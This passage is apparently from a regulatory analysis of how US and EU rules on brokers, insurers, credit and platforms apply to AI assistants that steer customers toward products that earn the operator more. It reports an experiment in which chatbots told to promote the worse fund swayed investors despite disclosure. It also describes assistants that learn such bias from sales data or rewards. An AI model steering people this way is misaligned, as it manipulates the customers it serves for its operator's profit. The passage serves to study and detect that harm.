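Brokers must follow Regulation Best Interest, and investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty, whether a person or a program gives the advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, point out that a broker can't satisfy Regulation Best Interest through disclosure alone, and must consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. They cite the SEC's view that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products isn't in a customer's best interest.

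That describes Fund A and Fund B, so the law already forbids the assistant's advice if the firm can offer both funds. The law is less useful when two products suit a client equally well, because each recommendation could meet the standard on its own, and only a count of how often each product is recommended would reveal the conflict of interest.

The SEC's annual priorities partly determine whether an examiner looks for such a pattern. AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities* reports that the fiscal 2026 priorities included checking whether automated recommendations matched firms' disclosures and investors' profiles. The assistant could pass a simple version of that check by recommending a broad stock fund to a client who wants one. The client's profile doesn't specify an issuer, so the examiner would also have to compare fees.

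On October 23, 2026, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal 2027, which include advisers' fiduciary duties, conflicts of interest and investment recommendations. They also include "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI, according to *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026). *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that examiners will look at conflicts over fees and carry out new reviews under Regulation Best Interest. An examiner could easily test an AI assistant under these headings, but the announcement doesn't call for it. The SEC oversees more than 34,000 firms and other organizations, so it is unlikely to examine most assistants closely in any one year.

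The SEC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Examination Priorities* (2026) creates no new duties. According to its disclaimer, it represents staff views and has no legal force.

FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, comes closer to identifying the cause of learned steering. In its 2026 oversight report, it warns that a badly designed reward could lead an AI agent to make decisions that hurt investors. It also suggests that firms log prompts and answers and record which model version they used. A firm that did this would have most of what an examiner needs for the third and fourth requests. But FINRA doesn't tell firms to compare recommendations with margins, so a firm could keep complete logs and still not find the bias.

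### Insurance, credit and ordinary shopping

U.S. states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which has developed an AI evaluation tool that states began to pilot in 2026. The tool is a set of questionnaires about how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems carry high risk and what data they use. The answers about data could reveal that an AI sales assistant learned from agents' past recommendations. But the insurer describes its own systems, and the tool does not test whether they favor profitable policies. An examiner would have to follow up on the answers to find out whether a system had learned to do this.

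Nearly every state also has a best-interest rule for sales of annuities, contracts that usually provide retirement income. The rule forbids sellers from putting their own financial interest first, and it could apply to an assistant that recommended the wrong annuity. It doesn't cover most other kinds of insurance.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau came close to addressing the problem directly for loans and credit cards. In a 2024 circular, it warned that comparison-shopping sites could break the federal ban on abusive practices by steering people toward products based on what the site earned. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The ban remains in force, so the bureau or a state could still bring such a case.

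Even the circular might not have covered a site whose model had learned from past sales. The site could have argued that its recommendations weren't "based on" payment, because the model had no data on payments. The law itself is broader, since it forbids taking unreasonable advantage of people who reasonably rely on a company to act in their interests.

Ordinary shops have the fewest duties. A store's assistant can generally recommend the store's most profitable moisturizer as long as it doesn't mislead anyone. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, argue that AI agents should owe users the same loyalty that a human agent owes a client. They cite Walmart's chief executive, who said that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. People with more to buy may be more likely to use an assistant, so that gap isn't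 evidence of steering. A duty of loyalty would remove the need to prove intent, but someone would still have to detect the steering.

### European rules

The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, covers the assistant more directly than its technology laws do. As Greubel and colleagues explain, a chatbot that uses a client's circumstances to recommend a particular fund is generally giving investment advice. The firm must then act in the client's best interests, manage its conflicts of interest and consider whether an equivalent product would meet the client's needs. Using software doesn't reduce that responsibility. An examiner could apply these duties to Fund A without asking how the assistant came to favor it.

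MiFID II also forbids firms to pay staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that programming an AI system to favor a product falls under a comparable rule. That would help when a firm instructs its assistant to steer clients, but a firm whose assistant learned to do so from sales data could reply that it never programmed the assistant to favor anything.

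The EU's AI Act would probably miss a model that has learned to favor its operator's more profitable products. The Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but not whose interests the system serves. Its ban on manipulative AI applies only under strict conditions, and it doesn't list personalized investment advice as a high-risk use.

The Digital Services Act gives regulators strong powers over online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can demand data and an explanation of how a recommendation system works, and approved researchers can request internal data to study risks to society. A researcher who obtained a large marketplace's records might well find that its system had learned to favor more profitable products.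 The audits are less likely to find this, because they check whether a company has met its duties under the Act, none of which forbids recommending the most profitable products. These rules would not cover the investment firm's own website, since it isn't that kind of platform.

The Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preferencing by the very largest platforms is the rule best suited to learned steering. It covers virtual assistants as well as search pages, even if the assistant gives only one answer, and it doesn't depend on intent. The Commission can demand access to data, algorithms and test results. If the investment firm's assistant belonged to such a platform and the Commission had designated that service under the Act, a preference for in-house funds learned from old sales could break the rule just as a hard-coded one could. But the ban covers only favoring the platform's own products,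 so an assistant that learned to prefer whichever outside company paid the highest commission would not violate it.

### Whether disclosure would be enough

A regulator could leave the assistant unexamined and require the firm to tell clients that it may profit from their choice. Greubel and colleagues tested something similar in an online experiment with 3,700 people, 2,300 of whom played investors.

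Each investor decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers. Both funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For an investment of x units, the share of the market's growth that an investor kept depended on

amount kept = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

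With 100 units, this gives 89.2 for Provider A and 91.2 for Provider B. With 45 units, it gives 39.1 and 37.8. Provider A is better below about 67 units, and Provider B is better above that. Because both funds follow the same index, market movements don't change which provider is better. The researchers therefore had a suitability benchmark that didn't depend on anyone's risk preferences.

Some investors got advice from a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to promote a randomly chosen provider. In one version, the chatbot appeared as a neutral adviser. In another, investors learned that it came from their bank and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investors' choices. A third group talked to human participants and knew that those participants earned a commission.

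| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, with its interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human adviser, with the commission disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by about 29 percentage points, and disclosing the bank's interest raised it again by less than one point.

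Only 569 of the 3,700 investors talked to a chatbot that was promoting the worse fund, so the comparison between the two chatbots has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Disclosure could have helped by as much as 9 points, but even that would have undone only about a third of the damage.

The disclosure also didn't tell investors how large the bonus was or which choice triggered it, so they couldn't tell whether to distrust the recommendation. A message saying "We earn $65 a year more if you choose Fund A" might work better. In addition, the second chatbot came with both a bank's name and a warning. If people trust banks, the name could have canceled out some of the warning's effect. Still, the result agrees with Salvi and colleagues' study of books, where "Sponsored" labels made no statistically significant difference.

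The chatbots in both experiments followed instructions, so someone knew what to disclose. A firm that hasn't discovered a learned bias could publish only a general warning, even vaguer than the one in the experiment. In a statement from the University of Bayreuth (2026), Herweg says that providers should have to use monitoring and audits to keep AI advice in line with customers' interests.

Greubel and colleagues suggest that low customer satisfaction could trigger an audit. Investors rated the neutral chatbot lower when it had promoted the worse fund, but only slightly (3.75 out of 5 instead of 4.08). An investment firm would struggle to notice a gap that small when clients have other reasons to be unhappy, especially without a comparison group.

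One useful idea from regulators is to screen for products that are worse in every relevant way. If a firm offers two products with equivalent benefits and one always leaves the client with less money, the firm shouldn't recommend that one unless it documents why it suits the client better. An examiner could apply this rule to a recommendation system's logs by listing every time it recommended the worse product to a client who could have bought the better one, then checking for a recorded reason. The screen would work whether the preference came from a prompt, old sales records or a mistake, but it wouldn't catch a preference between equally suitable products.
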